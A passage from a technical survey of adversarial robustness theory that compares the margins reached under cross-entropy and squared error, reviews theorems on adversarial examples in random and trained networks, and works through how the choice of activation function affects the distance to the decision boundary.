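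Two points are enough to see the effect. Put (11, 1) in the positive class and (9, 1) in the negative class. They are 2 apart, so the best training margin is 1, with the boundary at x₁ = 10. Cross-entropy instead leads to the solution of

minimize w₁² + w₂² + b² subject to 11w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 and 9w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ −1.

Subtracting the second constraint from the first shows that w₁ is at least 1. At w₁ = 1, the constraints require w₂ + b = −10, and a larger w₁ would require a sum further from zero. The split with the smallest sum of squares is w₂ = b = −5. The boundary is therefore x₁ − 5x₂ − 5 = 0, and both points are 1/√26, or about 0.196, away from it. With r = (0, 1), Δ = 1, B = −5 and γ = 1, the bound also gives 1/√26.

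The boundary still passes through (10, 1), midway between the points, but it is tilted. The shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class of (11, 1) moves it to about (10.96, 1.19). Nearly all of the change is in x₂, which is constant in the training data.

Nar and colleagues argue that the margin is more likely to be poor if the data occupy few dimensions, because there are then more directions r_k to sum over. But a direction with Δ_k = 0 adds nothing to the sum. Σ Δ_k² is the squared distance from the origin to the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that the shared coordinates define. The points (11, 0) and (9, 0) also lie on a line, but it passes through the origin, and cross-entropy finds the best boundary for them. The margin also depends on the size of the extra coordinate that b multiplies. If it always equalled 10 instead of 1, the second constraint on the original two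 points would become 9w₁ + w₂ + 10b ≤ −1, and the first would change in the same way. The solution would then have a w₂ of only about −0.1 and a training margin of 0.995. The poor margin therefore results from an off-centre dataset combined with a penalized intercept, and low dimension alone does not cause it.

Subtracting the mean from the data may not help, because only the support vectors affect the bound. Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate the bound for data in which only the support vectors share the coordinates Δ_k, but nobody knows which points these are until training is over. Their version is correct only if γ is the best margin for the support vectors alone, not for all the points. If we add a positive point at (9.1, 0.5) to the example, the cross-entropy boundary and its training margin of 0.196 do not change, but the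 best margin for all the points falls to about 0.25. The bound as stated would then be about 0.16, which is too low because the actual margin is still 0.196. Both papers also give a looser bound for data that do not lie exactly on a flat, but the proof works only if B and Δ_k never have opposite signs.

### Squared error on the same data

Squared error on raw outputs, with targets of +1 and −1, has a finite minimum. If there are more weights than training points, many choices of weights usually fit the targets exactly, and gradient descent from zero reaches the one with the smallest norm. For the points (11, 1) and (9, 1), an exact fit requires

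11w₁ + w₂ + b = 1 and 9w₁ + w₂ + b = −1.

With squared error, the smallest solution is again w₁ = 1 and w₂ = b = −5, which gives the same tilted boundary and training margin of 0.196.

Each step of gradient descent on a linear model adds a multiple of every training point to w and the same multiple of 1 to b. If every point has coordinate Δ_k along r_k, the component of w along r_k changes by Δ_k times the change in b. If w and b start at zero, that component therefore always equals BΔ_k. Nar and colleagues' proof relies on this equality, so their bound also applies to a linear model trained from zero with squared error, using the value of B that this training produces.

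Nar and colleagues expect other well-known losses to fail too. For linear classifiers, their remedy is to keep the logarithmic loss but apply it to the differences between points of opposite classes, which removes the intercept from training. In the example, the only difference is (2, 0), so w points along x₁. Choosing the intercept afterwards gives a training margin of 1, an improvement that comes from removing the intercept from training rather than from replacing cross-entropy.

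The starting point matters for squared error, because gradient descent reaches the exact fit closest to where it began. Starting from w = 0 and b = −10, squared error would lead to the best boundary, x₁ = 10, while cross-entropy would still tend to the tilted boundary.

On other datasets the two losses produce different boundaries, and either loss can produce the more robust one. Take two points on a line, −1 in the negative class and 9 in the positive class. Squared error fits both targets exactly with w = 0.2 and b = −0.8. This puts the boundary at 4, which is 5 away from each point, the largest margin possible. Cross-entropy minimizes w² + b² subject to w − b ≥ 1 and 9w + b ≥ 1. The solution is w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which puts the boundary at 1, only 2 away from the negative point.

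With a positive point added at 1, cross-entropy gives w = 1 and b = 0, so its boundary is at 0 and its training margin is 1, the best possible. Squared error cannot fit the three targets exactly with two weights. The least-squares line has slope 1/7 and intercept −2/21, so its boundary is at 2/3, only 1/3 from the point at 1.

The point at 9 is far on the correct side of the boundary, so it adds almost nothing to the cross-entropy loss. Squared error penalizes an output above 1 there, which flattens the line and moves the boundary to the right. If this point were at M instead of 9, the training margin under squared error would be 4/(M + 3), which tends to zero as M grows. Under cross-entropy, the margin would stay at 1.

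| Training points | Best training margin | Cross-entropy, in the limit | Squared error, from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) negative; (11, 1) positive | 1 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| −1 negative; 9 positive | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| −1 negative; 1 and 9 positive | 1 | 1 | 0.333 |

A larger training margin does not guarantee a lower flipped fraction at every perturbation size. Suppose the two points in the second row are also the test inputs. A perturbation of size 3 can flip one of them under cross-entropy and neither under squared error. A perturbation of size 6 can flip both under squared error but still only one under cross-entropy, because the point at 9 is 8 away from the cross-entropy boundary.

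### Two-layer networks under cross-entropy

Part of the theory for linear classifiers carries over to networks. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, review earlier theorems on two-layer ReLU networks, which assume gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, its weights grow without limit and their direction converges. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

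minimize ‖θ‖² subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 for every training point,

where θ contains all the weights and f(x) is the network's output.

For a linear classifier, the norm of w determines how quickly the output changes with the input, so a small norm means a large margin. For a network, ‖θ‖ does not determine the distance to the boundary in this way. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite settings in which the limit provably has a smaller training margin than another network could achieve.

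Even if the limit is the best possible, training may never get near it. The same paper analyses a network with one input, two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and 1. The loss is exp(−y f(x)), which is almost the same as cross-entropy when y f(x) is large. The best boundary is at 0, with a training margin of 1. Let w₁ and w₂ be the units' input weights and b₁ and b₂ their biases. Late in training, the boundary is at

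(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator of this fraction tends to a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows like log t, so the boundary approaches 0 like 1/log t. The usual initialization sets the biases to zero, so a network that classifies both points correctly at the start has its boundary at exactly 0, the best position. Training first moves the boundary away from 0 and then slowly brings it back.

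In about 10% of successful runs, the numerator tends to a value of at least 1. The denominator then has to reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. A theorem about the limit of cross-entropy may therefore be of little use for understanding a network after a few hundred passes through the data.

### Step size under squared error

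For squared error, Nar and Sastry use the fact that gradient descent with a fixed step size δ can settle at a minimum only if the curvature of the loss there is at most 2/δ in every direction. At a sharper minimum, each step overshoots by more than the one before. This bound doesn't limit the weights of a linear model, because the curvature depends only on the data, but in a two-layer network the curvature also depends on the weights.

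The argument is simplest without biases. Let V_k be the incoming weights of hidden unit k and W_k its outgoing weights. For each unit, add up the matrices x xᵀ over the training points that activate it, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of any of these sums. The loss has a curvature of at least λ‖W_k‖² in some direction of V_k, and at least λ‖V_k‖² in some direction of W_k. Both can be at most 2/δ, so

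‖W_k‖ ‖V_k‖ ≤ 2/(δλ).

If no input activates more than n units, the network's Lipschitz constant L is at most 2n/(δλ). The full theorem allows for biases. Let β be the largest absolute bias, and let μ be the largest norm of the summed training points that activate any one unit. Then, for almost every random initialization from which training converges,

L ≤ n √(2/(δλ)) × [ 2μβ/λ + √(|2/δ − β²|/λ) ].

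An upper bound on L gives a lower bound on the training margin. Suppose the outputs for the two classes differ by at least G and the decision threshold is halfway between them. The output must then change by at least G/2 before a prediction changes, so the training margin is at least G/(2L). If the classifier fits targets of 0 and 1 exactly, G is 1.

The bound is useful only if λ is not too small. For λ to be positive, the training points that activate each hidden unit must span the input space. For CIFAR-10, at least 3,072 linearly independent images would have to activate each unit. Even then, λ could be tiny, because natural images vary very little in many directions. Nar and Sastry also conclude that convergence with a larger step size implies a smaller Lipschitz constant L. But in the case without biases, such convergence guarantees only a smaller upper limit on L, and L itself may already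 be far below that limit.

This argument does not work for cross-entropy on separable data, because the curvature tends to zero as the outputs grow. Nar and Sastry therefore analyse the limiting direction of the weights instead, again with infinitely small steps. They scale the limiting network so that its outputs are at least 1 for one class and at most −1 for the other, with equality at the support vectors. Its Lipschitz constant is then at most

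m √s / √λ′.

Here s is the largest number of support vectors that activate the same hidden unit, and m is the smallest number of hidden units such that every support vector activates at least one of them. Each hidden unit has a matrix X whose columns are the support vectors that activate it, and λ′ is the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX across all the units. Since the scaled output has to change by at least 1 to reach zero, the training margin is at least √λ′ / (m √s).

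For this cross-entropy bound to be useful, the support vectors that activate each hidden unit must be linearly independent, so a unit can have at most as many of them as there are input dimensions. Squared error instead requires each unit to have enough training points to span the input space, and extra points do no harm. Under cross-entropy, even linearly independent support vectors can give a poor bound. For example, (11, 1) and (9, 1) are so nearly parallel that the smallest eigenvalue is only 0.02.

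The two theorems compare only the margin guarantees for each loss, so neither shows that squared error gives larger margins. If the support vectors are linearly dependent, the guarantee for cross-entropy disappears, but the margin may still be large. Nar and Sastry do show plots in which a small network has consistently larger margins with squared error.

The step-size argument may also apply to cross-entropy with soft labels, such as 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. Soft labels give cross-entropy a finite minimum with non-zero curvature, which is why *Product-Stability* (2026) uses them in its proof that gradient descent can converge even with step sizes near the 2/δ limit. Such a minimum must satisfy the same curvature condition as one under squared error, so part of the contrast that Nar and Sastry draw comes from using hard labels.

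### From features back to inputs

Nar and colleagues apply their linear bound to deep networks by treating the last hidden layer's outputs (its features) as the data. They argue that these features tend to have low rank, and they found a rank of 2 in one ReLU network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. They infer from the low rank that small changes to the features can flip the prediction.

However, a small margin in feature space need not mean a small margin in input space, because an attacker can change the features only by changing the input. If every possible input produces features in the same affine subspace, no perturbation can move them out of it, so the boundary's tilt in directions outside that subspace does not make the classifier more vulnerable.

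Their own proof of low rank describes such a case. It assumes that the last hidden layer is linear and that its weight matrix starts at zero. The matrix's rank then never exceeds 1, so the features of every input, not just the training points, lie on one line through the origin. Every Δ_k perpendicular to this line is zero, and the bound allows the best possible margin. The argument would work only if the training features lay in a flat that does not pass through the origin and small input perturbations could push features off it.

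Low rank also arises with losses other than cross-entropy. Nar and Sastry prove that in a deep network with only linear layers, a single output and a penalty on the squared weights, every weight matrix converges to rank 1 under any differentiable loss.

### Very wide networks under squared error

Hu and colleagues prove a result about all possible inputs from the two classes, including test inputs. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and gradient descent trains only the hidden weights, using squared error with an optional penalty on the weights. The network must be wide enough to be in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, where the weights barely move during training and the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. All inputs have length 1, each has only one correct label, and the two classes are at least 2γ apart.

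Under these and some technical conditions, there is a positive constant C such that the boundary is at least C away from every possible input of either class. This holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the training set and the network grow. The flipped fraction is then zero for perturbations smaller than C.

However, any network that gives every possible input a nonzero output of the correct sign has a positive margin between the inputs and the decision boundary, including one trained with cross-entropy. This is because the set of possible inputs is closed and bounded and the network's output is continuous. The theorem adds that the same C works for every training set size, but it gives no value for C, which could be far too small to matter in practice. No matching theorem shows that the margin under cross-entropy shrinks to zero, or even that it is smaller than C.

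Hu and colleagues remark that their result also covers L-infinity perturbations, but their inequality between the norms is a misprint. They state that the L-infinity norm is at least √d times the L2 norm, where d is the number of input values. The vector (1, 0) is a counterexample, since both of its norms are 1. The correct inequality is

L-infinity norm ≥ L2 norm / √d.

An L2 margin of C guarantees an L-infinity margin of only C/√d, which follows from the earlier conversion between pixel limits and L2 distances.

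Hu and colleagues expected their findings to hold beyond very wide networks. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) confirms this for their results on how quickly classification error falls as the training set grows. But a network can have a low classification error on unperturbed inputs and still have very small margins, so this result does not extend the robustness theorem.

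### When the two losses give the same classifier

The points (11, 1) and (9, 1) illustrate a more general pattern. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) distinguishes squared error, which gives every training point a score y w·x of exactly 1 if it can fit the targets exactly, from the SVM, which requires only a score of at least 1. If every training point is a support vector, the SVM also gives every point a score of exactly 1, so the two solutions are identical. Cross-entropy, which tends to the SVM solution, then has the same boundary as squared error.

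The smallest exact fit can be written as w = Σ aᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, and it is also the SVM solution if and only if no coefficient aᵢ is negative. With the constant coordinate included, the coefficients for (11, 1) and (9, 1) are 23 and 28, so the losses give the same solution. They give different solutions for (−1, 1) and (9, 1), where the coefficients are 0.74 and −0.06.

In high dimensions, random points are nearly perpendicular to each other. Each point's score then depends almost entirely on its own coefficient, which has to be positive for the score to equal 1. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, turn this into a theorem for linear classifiers without an intercept. If the d features are independent standard normal variables and there are n training points, then

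d > 10 n ln n + n − 1

is enough for every point to be a support vector, with a probability of at least 1 − 2/n. For 1,000 points, this means about 70,000 features. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it would mean about 5.5 million, whereas each image has only 3,072 values.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, and in experiments Muthukumar and colleagues saw the losses produce the same classifier more often than their theory predicts. But *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) proves that for independent features the dimension must grow faster than the number of points. For Gaussian features, the transition to this regime is abrupt. Linear classifiers on raw CIFAR-10 pixels are therefore probably far from it, although a very wide network may have enough features.

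Later work covers more models and losses. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) extends the exact result to many kernel methods, which are linear classifiers on a large set of fixed features. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2023) shows that, for two or more classes, a broad family of convex losses leads to approximately the same solution as squared error. Whether the losses give the same function still depends on the features. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) shows this with two fits to 32 training points that weight the features differently. In one fit, all 32 points are support vectors and the losses give the same function, while in the other only 18 are and the functions clearly differ.

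Even when the losses produce the same classifier, its predictions can be very easy to flip. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) studies the smallest exact fit to the labels when the input is a single number and the features are sine and cosine waves of many frequencies. In its simplest example, the n training points are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, and all have the label +1. The fitted function equals 1 at each training point and stays just above zero almost everywhere else, but dips below zero right next to each training point. By symmetry, every training point is a support vector, so cross-entropy would lead to the same boundaries.

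The classifier in this example labels almost every input correctly, yet a perturbation of at most 1/n is enough to reach a dip. Narang and colleagues prove for a more general version that, as n grows, the ordinary error can tend to zero while the share of inputs whose classification can be flipped by a perturbation of order 1/n tends to one. The labels contain no errors, and the model could represent a robust classifier. The fragility comes from choosing the smallest exact fit in these features, so switching between the two losses would not remove it when both lead to that fit.

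## What theory says about activations in random networks

A network with random weights has not been trained, so if small perturbations can flip its predictions, the training loss cannot be the only cause of this vulnerability. Most theorems on such networks concern a single output whose sign gives the predicted class. A "flip" here means only that the sign changes, since an untrained network's predictions are neither right nor wrong.

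In the usual set-up, the weights are normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The input x has d entries and norm √d, so its entries are typically of order one.

A linear classifier with output w·x shows the main effect. The output is a standard normal variable, so its size is about 1, and its gradient, w, also has norm close to 1. The distance from the input to the boundary, |w·x|/‖w‖, is therefore about 1, while the input has norm √d. For an input with as many values as a CIFAR-10 image (3,072), that distance is about 1/55 of the input's norm, or 1.8%. Such a small perturbation is enough to reach the boundary because the small changes to individual entries all push the output in the same direction.

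The argument also applies to a network if its output is at most of order one, its gradient is at least of order one, and the gradient changes little over a distance of order one. A single step of that length along or against the gradient then flips the sign of the output. The third condition is the hardest to prove, and the shape of the activation could affect whether it holds.

### From ReLU to general activations

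In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied random ReLU networks of constant depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for any fixed nonzero input x, with probability tending to 1 as the input dimension d grows, following the gradient flips the sign of the network's output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof allows the gradient to change along the path as long as its norm stays large. Switching off ReLU units has the same effect as deleting columns from the next weight matrix. Because that matrix has far more columns than rows, the remaining columns can still produce an output in any direction. The gradient norm therefore stays above a constant throughout a ball around the input, and the network's output reaches zero before the path leaves the ball.

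For networks with one hidden layer, *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for narrowing layers and shows that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. It proves separate theorems for smooth activations and ReLU. The smooth theorem requires the activation and its derivative to be Lipschitz, and the number of hidden units k to grow more slowly than exponentially in the input dimension d. The ReLU theorem requires k to be at least about d log² d and at most about exp(d^0.24).

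Both proofs rely on the fact that moving the input by a distance of 1 typically changes a hidden unit's input by only about 1/√d. The slope of a smooth activation then changes by a similarly small amount. A ReLU's slope can jump between 0 and 1, but only if the unit's input was close to zero. With d = 3,072, a perturbation of length 1 in a fixed direction perpendicular to x switches only about 0.6% of the units on or off, so the kink at zero has little effect on the gradient, although it makes the proof harder.

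Bubeck and colleagues also tested untrained networks. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a gradient step flipped all 10,000 samples. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once d and k were large enough.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to ReLU networks of any constant depth. Layers may widen or narrow, but the narrowest must be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. With probability at least 1 − δ, a gradient step flips the sign at a relative size of at most

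‖perturbation‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ C^ℓ √(log(1/δ)/d),

where ℓ is the number of hidden layers and C is a constant. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly with depth.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) gives the most general result for fully connected networks. The widths must grow with d, but they can grow at any rate. The activation must be continuous and not constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh, softplus, SiLU and GELU all qualify, and each layer can have a different one. Montanari and Wu prove that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, but not that it is nearly linear in every direction. They note that this near-linearity does not simply follow from the smoothness of the activation.

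These theorems give upper limits on the distance to the boundary. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved a matching lower limit for infinitely wide ReLU networks, and they say it extends easily to other activations. With high probability, no perturbation much shorter than ‖x‖/√d changes the sign of the output, up to logarithmic factors. However, if one fixes a direction before drawing the random weights, the input can usually move a constant fraction of its norm in that direction without crossing a boundary.

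### How much the activation changes the distance

A first-order estimate for a wide network with one hidden layer shows how the distance depends on the activation s. Let

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_j s(w_j·x),

where each output weight a_j is +1 or −1 at random. Since x has norm √d, each w_j·x is a standard normal variable, which we can call g. In the average of f(x)², the products of different units cancel because their signs are independent, which leaves E[s(g)²]. The gradient is

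∇f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_j s′(w_j·x) w_j.

Each w_j has a norm close to 1, so the average of ‖∇f(x)‖² is close to E[s′(g)²]. In a wide network, the output is approximately normal and the gradient norm is nearly constant. The distance |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is then about R|z|, where z is a standard normal variable and

R = √(E[s(g)²] / E[s′(g)²]).

For ReLU, g is positive half the time, so both averages are 1/2 and R is 1. For tanh, the averages are 0.394 and 0.464, so R is about 0.92. A perturbation of length 1 should flip the output of about 68% of random ReLU networks at a given input, and about 72% of random tanh networks. Neither value of R depends on d, so the activation changes a constant but not the 1/√d scaling.

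This argument is a heuristic on its own, because it assumes the network is linear between the input and the boundary, but theorems make it rigorous. Montanari and Wu prove that a gradient step of fixed length has exactly this flip probability in the limit of large d and k. Bubeck and colleagues show that the gradient is nearly constant in a ball around the input, so a much shorter perturbation in another direction can't flip the classification, at least for the widths and activations their theorems cover.

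The difference between 1 and 0.92 is not a reason to prefer ReLU. If an activation has a nonzero average, as ReLU does, its units add the same random constant to the output for every input. This constant makes one class more likely everywhere and increases the typical distance to the boundary, but an adjustable output bias could remove it without changing any gradient. The last column of the table shows R after subtracting the average of s(g) from the activation.

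| Activation | E[s(g)²] | E[s′(g)²] | R | R without the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Tanh | 0.394 | 0.464 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Softplus, α = 1 | 0.921 | 0.293 | 1.77 | 0.96 |

Nearly all of softplus's large apparent robustness advantage over the other activations comes from favouring one class. Without the averages, tanh is more robust than ReLU.

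No entry in the last column exceeds 1 because of the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which states that the variance of s(g) is at most E[s′(g)²]. An odd activation, meaning one with s(−u) = −s(u), has an average of zero, so its R cannot exceed 1. A linear unit reaches this limit, so no odd activation in a wide random network of this kind can make the typical distance longer than a linear unit does.

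The scale of the weights also matters, except for activations such as ReLU, for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If all the hidden weights become ten times larger, the estimated distance stays at 1 for ReLU but falls to about 0.42 for tanh. Most of the tanh units are then saturated, but the few whose inputs are still near zero respond ten times as steeply, and the overall gradient grows more than the output does. Montanari and Wu give an example of the opposite effect, in which the activation is max(0, u − 1) and the input vectors have very small norms. Every hidden unit is then in its flat region, so a small perturbation does not change the output.

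### Depth and convolution

Bartlett and colleagues show that some limit on depth is necessary for ReLU. If a random ReLU network has at least d³ hidden layers and these are wide enough, then with probability at least 0.9 its output is nearly the same for all inputs of a given norm. The sign never changes, so there is nothing to flip. This happens because each wide ReLU layer makes different inputs more alike. If two inputs are at an angle θ, the angle θ′ between them after the layer satisfies

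cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one layer and 60 degrees apart after two.

A tanh network without biases cannot have the same sign on every input, because f(−x) = −f(x). Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, uses this symmetry to prove a result that holds for any depth and width. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of an image, and each position holds several numbers, called channels. The theorem requires odd activations such as tanh, an even number of input channels and a random convolutional first layer. The other layers can have any weights that are independent of the first layer's.

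The proof compares the input with rotated copies of itself, in which the same rotation acts on the channels at every position. Because the network is odd, its output is positive for half of these copies and negative for the other half, ignoring outputs of exactly zero. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to any given set containing half of all rotations, so most copies are close to one with the opposite sign. The first layer's weights are equally likely in every orientation, so the original input is also likely to be close to a copy with the opposite sign. With c channels, the distance is at most τ‖x‖/√(c − 2) with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32). The proof shows that the perturbation exists but not how to find it. For ReLU, Daniely's corresponding theorem requires constant depth.

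In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) obtained the shorter distance of about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values, and showed that one gradient step finds the perturbation with probability at least 0.95. Their result requires that the depth be constant and that the number of channels not grow too much from layer to layer. The activation must be zero at zero and twice continuously differentiable with bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU. Its slopes at u and −u must also not both be close to zero for any u, which excludes tanh. Smooth versions of ReLU can meet these conditions. The exclusions come from the proof method, so they are not evidence that ReLU or tanh makes a convolutional network safer. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

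Both convolutional results are most informative when the input has many channels. A colour image has only three, so the results probably give little information about networks that take raw images as input.

### From random weights to trained ones

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled every 784-pixel image to a norm of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. They then searched near 1,000 images with gradient descent and, for most of them, found an adversarial example a few units away. These distances are somewhat longer than the random-network estimate but of the same order of magnitude, and a better search might have found shorter ones. The experiment did not compare activations.

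De Palma and colleagues compared random and trained networks. On MNIST, the distances were very similar in both, while on CIFAR-10 they were roughly a third as long in the trained networks.

For random networks, the estimates are 1.8% of the image's norm for CIFAR-10 and 0.26% for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. These also roughly match the DeepFool averages for trained networks mentioned earlier (2.3% and 0.19%).

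Training can, however, move the decision boundary much further from the inputs. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 30, so 1.8% of it is about 0.5. A perturbation of that size would change the predicted class in about two-thirds of random networks, but in the adversarially trained models that Bunzel collected, it does so for only about 17% of correctly classified images. High-dimensional inputs and common activations therefore don't make the short distances seen in random networks unavoidable.

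The theorems also assume a fixed input and weights drawn independently of it, whereas training adjusts the weights to the images and their labels. De Palma and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds after one kind of training, Bayesian inference, but only if the true labels come from a random network of the same kind. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether ordinary trained networks remain nearly linear around their inputs.

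The comparison of activations is even less certain to hold after training. The values of R assume that the hidden units' inputs have variance 1 and are independent of the output weights, and training can change both. For example, if training made the hidden weights of a tanh network much larger, the constant could move well away from 0.92.

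## What theory says about activations in trained networks

Theorists have proposed four ways the activation could affect the margins of a trained network. Common activations might be too close to linear, lead training to fragile solutions, bend too sharply, or respond too strongly to large inputs. The first and third proposals are opposite explanations, too little curvature and too much.

### Local linearity

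Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2015 that neural networks are fragile because they are too linear. In Nar and Sastry's summary of the argument, a shallow network is a linear function plus a constant over most of its input space, and in a linear function many tiny changes to the input can add up.

Suppose a linear output has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every input by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the output reduces it by about 3.1. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by 0.06.

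However, real differences between the classes add up in the same way. If two images differ by 0.1 in every input, in the direction the weights favour, their outputs differ by 31. A boundary halfway between them gives each a margin of 2.8, which is half the distance between the images and the most any classifier could give both. Linearity therefore harms robustness only when a large margin requires a curved boundary.

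The evidence for the linearity argument included a comparison with support vector machines (SVMs). SVMs with nonlinear features were much more robust than neural networks. Shallow networks were fragile too, so depth was not the cause. Nar and Sastry reply that the models also differ in their loss. SVMs usually minimize the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero once the score y f(x) reaches 1, while networks usually minimize cross-entropy. In Nar and Sastry's small ReLU network, changing only the loss changed the margins, so the activation cannot be the whole explanation.

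Their objection is sound, but the loss may explain less of the difference than they suggest. For a linear classifier on separable data, cross-entropy leads to the hard-margin SVM solution, except in how it treats the intercept. SVMs also use fixed features, whereas networks learn theirs. A comparison that changes the features, the loss and the intercept together cannot show which of them matters.

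It is also unclear whether a smooth activation would make a network much less linear. Montanari and Wu proved that wide random networks are nearly linear along the gradient, and their theorem covers tanh and softplus as well as ReLU.

### An example with clusters

Some data require a curved boundary, and for one family of such data, theorists have proved that training a ReLU network leads to a fragile solution. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) uses a simple version of this family. The inputs form K small clusters whose centres μ_1, …, μ_K have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The first K₁ clusters are labelled positive and the other K₂ negative. Training uses only these two labels, not cluster membership.

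Any two centres are √2, or 1.41, apart. No classifier can therefore give two centres with opposite labels margins that both exceed 0.71. Now consider a network with two ReLU units, one for each class:

f(x) = max(0, Σ μ_k·x over positive clusters) − max(0, Σ μ_k·x over negative clusters).

At a positive centre, the output is 1. An attacker can lower the input's component along every positive centre by r/√K and raise its component along every negative centre by the same amount. This perturbation has length r and lowers the output by K × r/√K = r√K. The output reaches zero at r = 1/√K, which is 0.32 for ten clusters and 0.1 for a hundred. The clusters are as far apart as before, but the attacker can now combine small changes in K directions.

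A more robust ReLU network has a separate unit for each cluster, with a negative bias. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) uses units that compute max(0, 4μ_k·x − 2) in the scale used here. Each unit stays off until the input's component along its cluster centre μ_k exceeds 0.5, so small changes towards many clusters have no effect. Starting from a cluster centre, a perturbation must have an L2 norm of at least 0.5 to bring the output to zero, however many clusters there are.

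### What the theorems prove about trained ReLU networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved the first result of this kind in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They studied two-layer ReLU networks whose training points are nearly perpendicular to each other. As described earlier, cross-entropy drives the weights to a limiting direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for having the smallest norm. They proved that in every such limit, a small perturbation can flip the network's prediction on each training point. The perturbation follows the sum of all the training points, each multiplied by its label. Moving against this sum lowers the input to every hidden unit that supports the positive class and raises it for every unit that supports the negative class. The result does not cover test inputs, and it generally requires fewer training points than input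 dimensions.

Frei and colleagues removed both limitations by assuming that the cluster centres, instead of the training points, are nearly perpendicular. Their centres have length √d, where d is the input dimension, and each class has at least a fixed share of the k clusters. They consider gradient descent with infinitely small steps on cross-entropy or a similar exponential loss. If the average loss over the n training points falls below 1/n, the network tends to a limit that classifies nearly every test input correctly, but a perturbation of length at most of order √(d/k) changes its prediction on nearly every test input. They also prove that there is an equally accurate ReLU network whose predictions change only under perturbations longer than √d/8.

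The result holds for any width and any starting point from which training reaches that loss. One fixed vector, subtracted from positive inputs and added to negative ones, flips the prediction on almost all test inputs, for every limit training could reach. Real adversarial examples often transfer between networks, but the theorem does not prove that this is why.

If the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular and the noise in each input coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the theorem requires about 1.4 million input dimensions for just two clusters. With 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, and noise smaller by a factor of √d, it allows up to nine clusters. The result may hold under weaker conditions, but the proof does not cover realistic image data.

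### Why a power of ReLU can help

Min and Vidal replace each ReLU unit, with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v, by

v · max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU unit. For an input x of length 1, the unit's output equals the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. When p is larger, the unit responds strongly only to inputs pointing in nearly the same direction as its weights.

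Comparing weight norms shows why this could change the solution. Multiplying w by a constant and dividing v by it leaves the unit's output unchanged, so the smallest combined squared norm of w and v is 2‖w‖|v|. In a network with one unit per class, each unit points along the average of its class's centres. The positive unit's cosine with each of its K₁ centres is 1/√K₁, so an output of 1 requires ‖w‖|v| = K₁^(p/2). With one unit per cluster, the positive class requires a total ‖w‖|v| of K₁. The table shows the result for six positive and four negative clusters, without biases.

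| Power p | Squared weight norm, one unit per class | Squared weight norm, one unit per cluster | Margin at a positive centre, one unit per class | Margin at a positive centre, one unit per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 8.9 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 45.4 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

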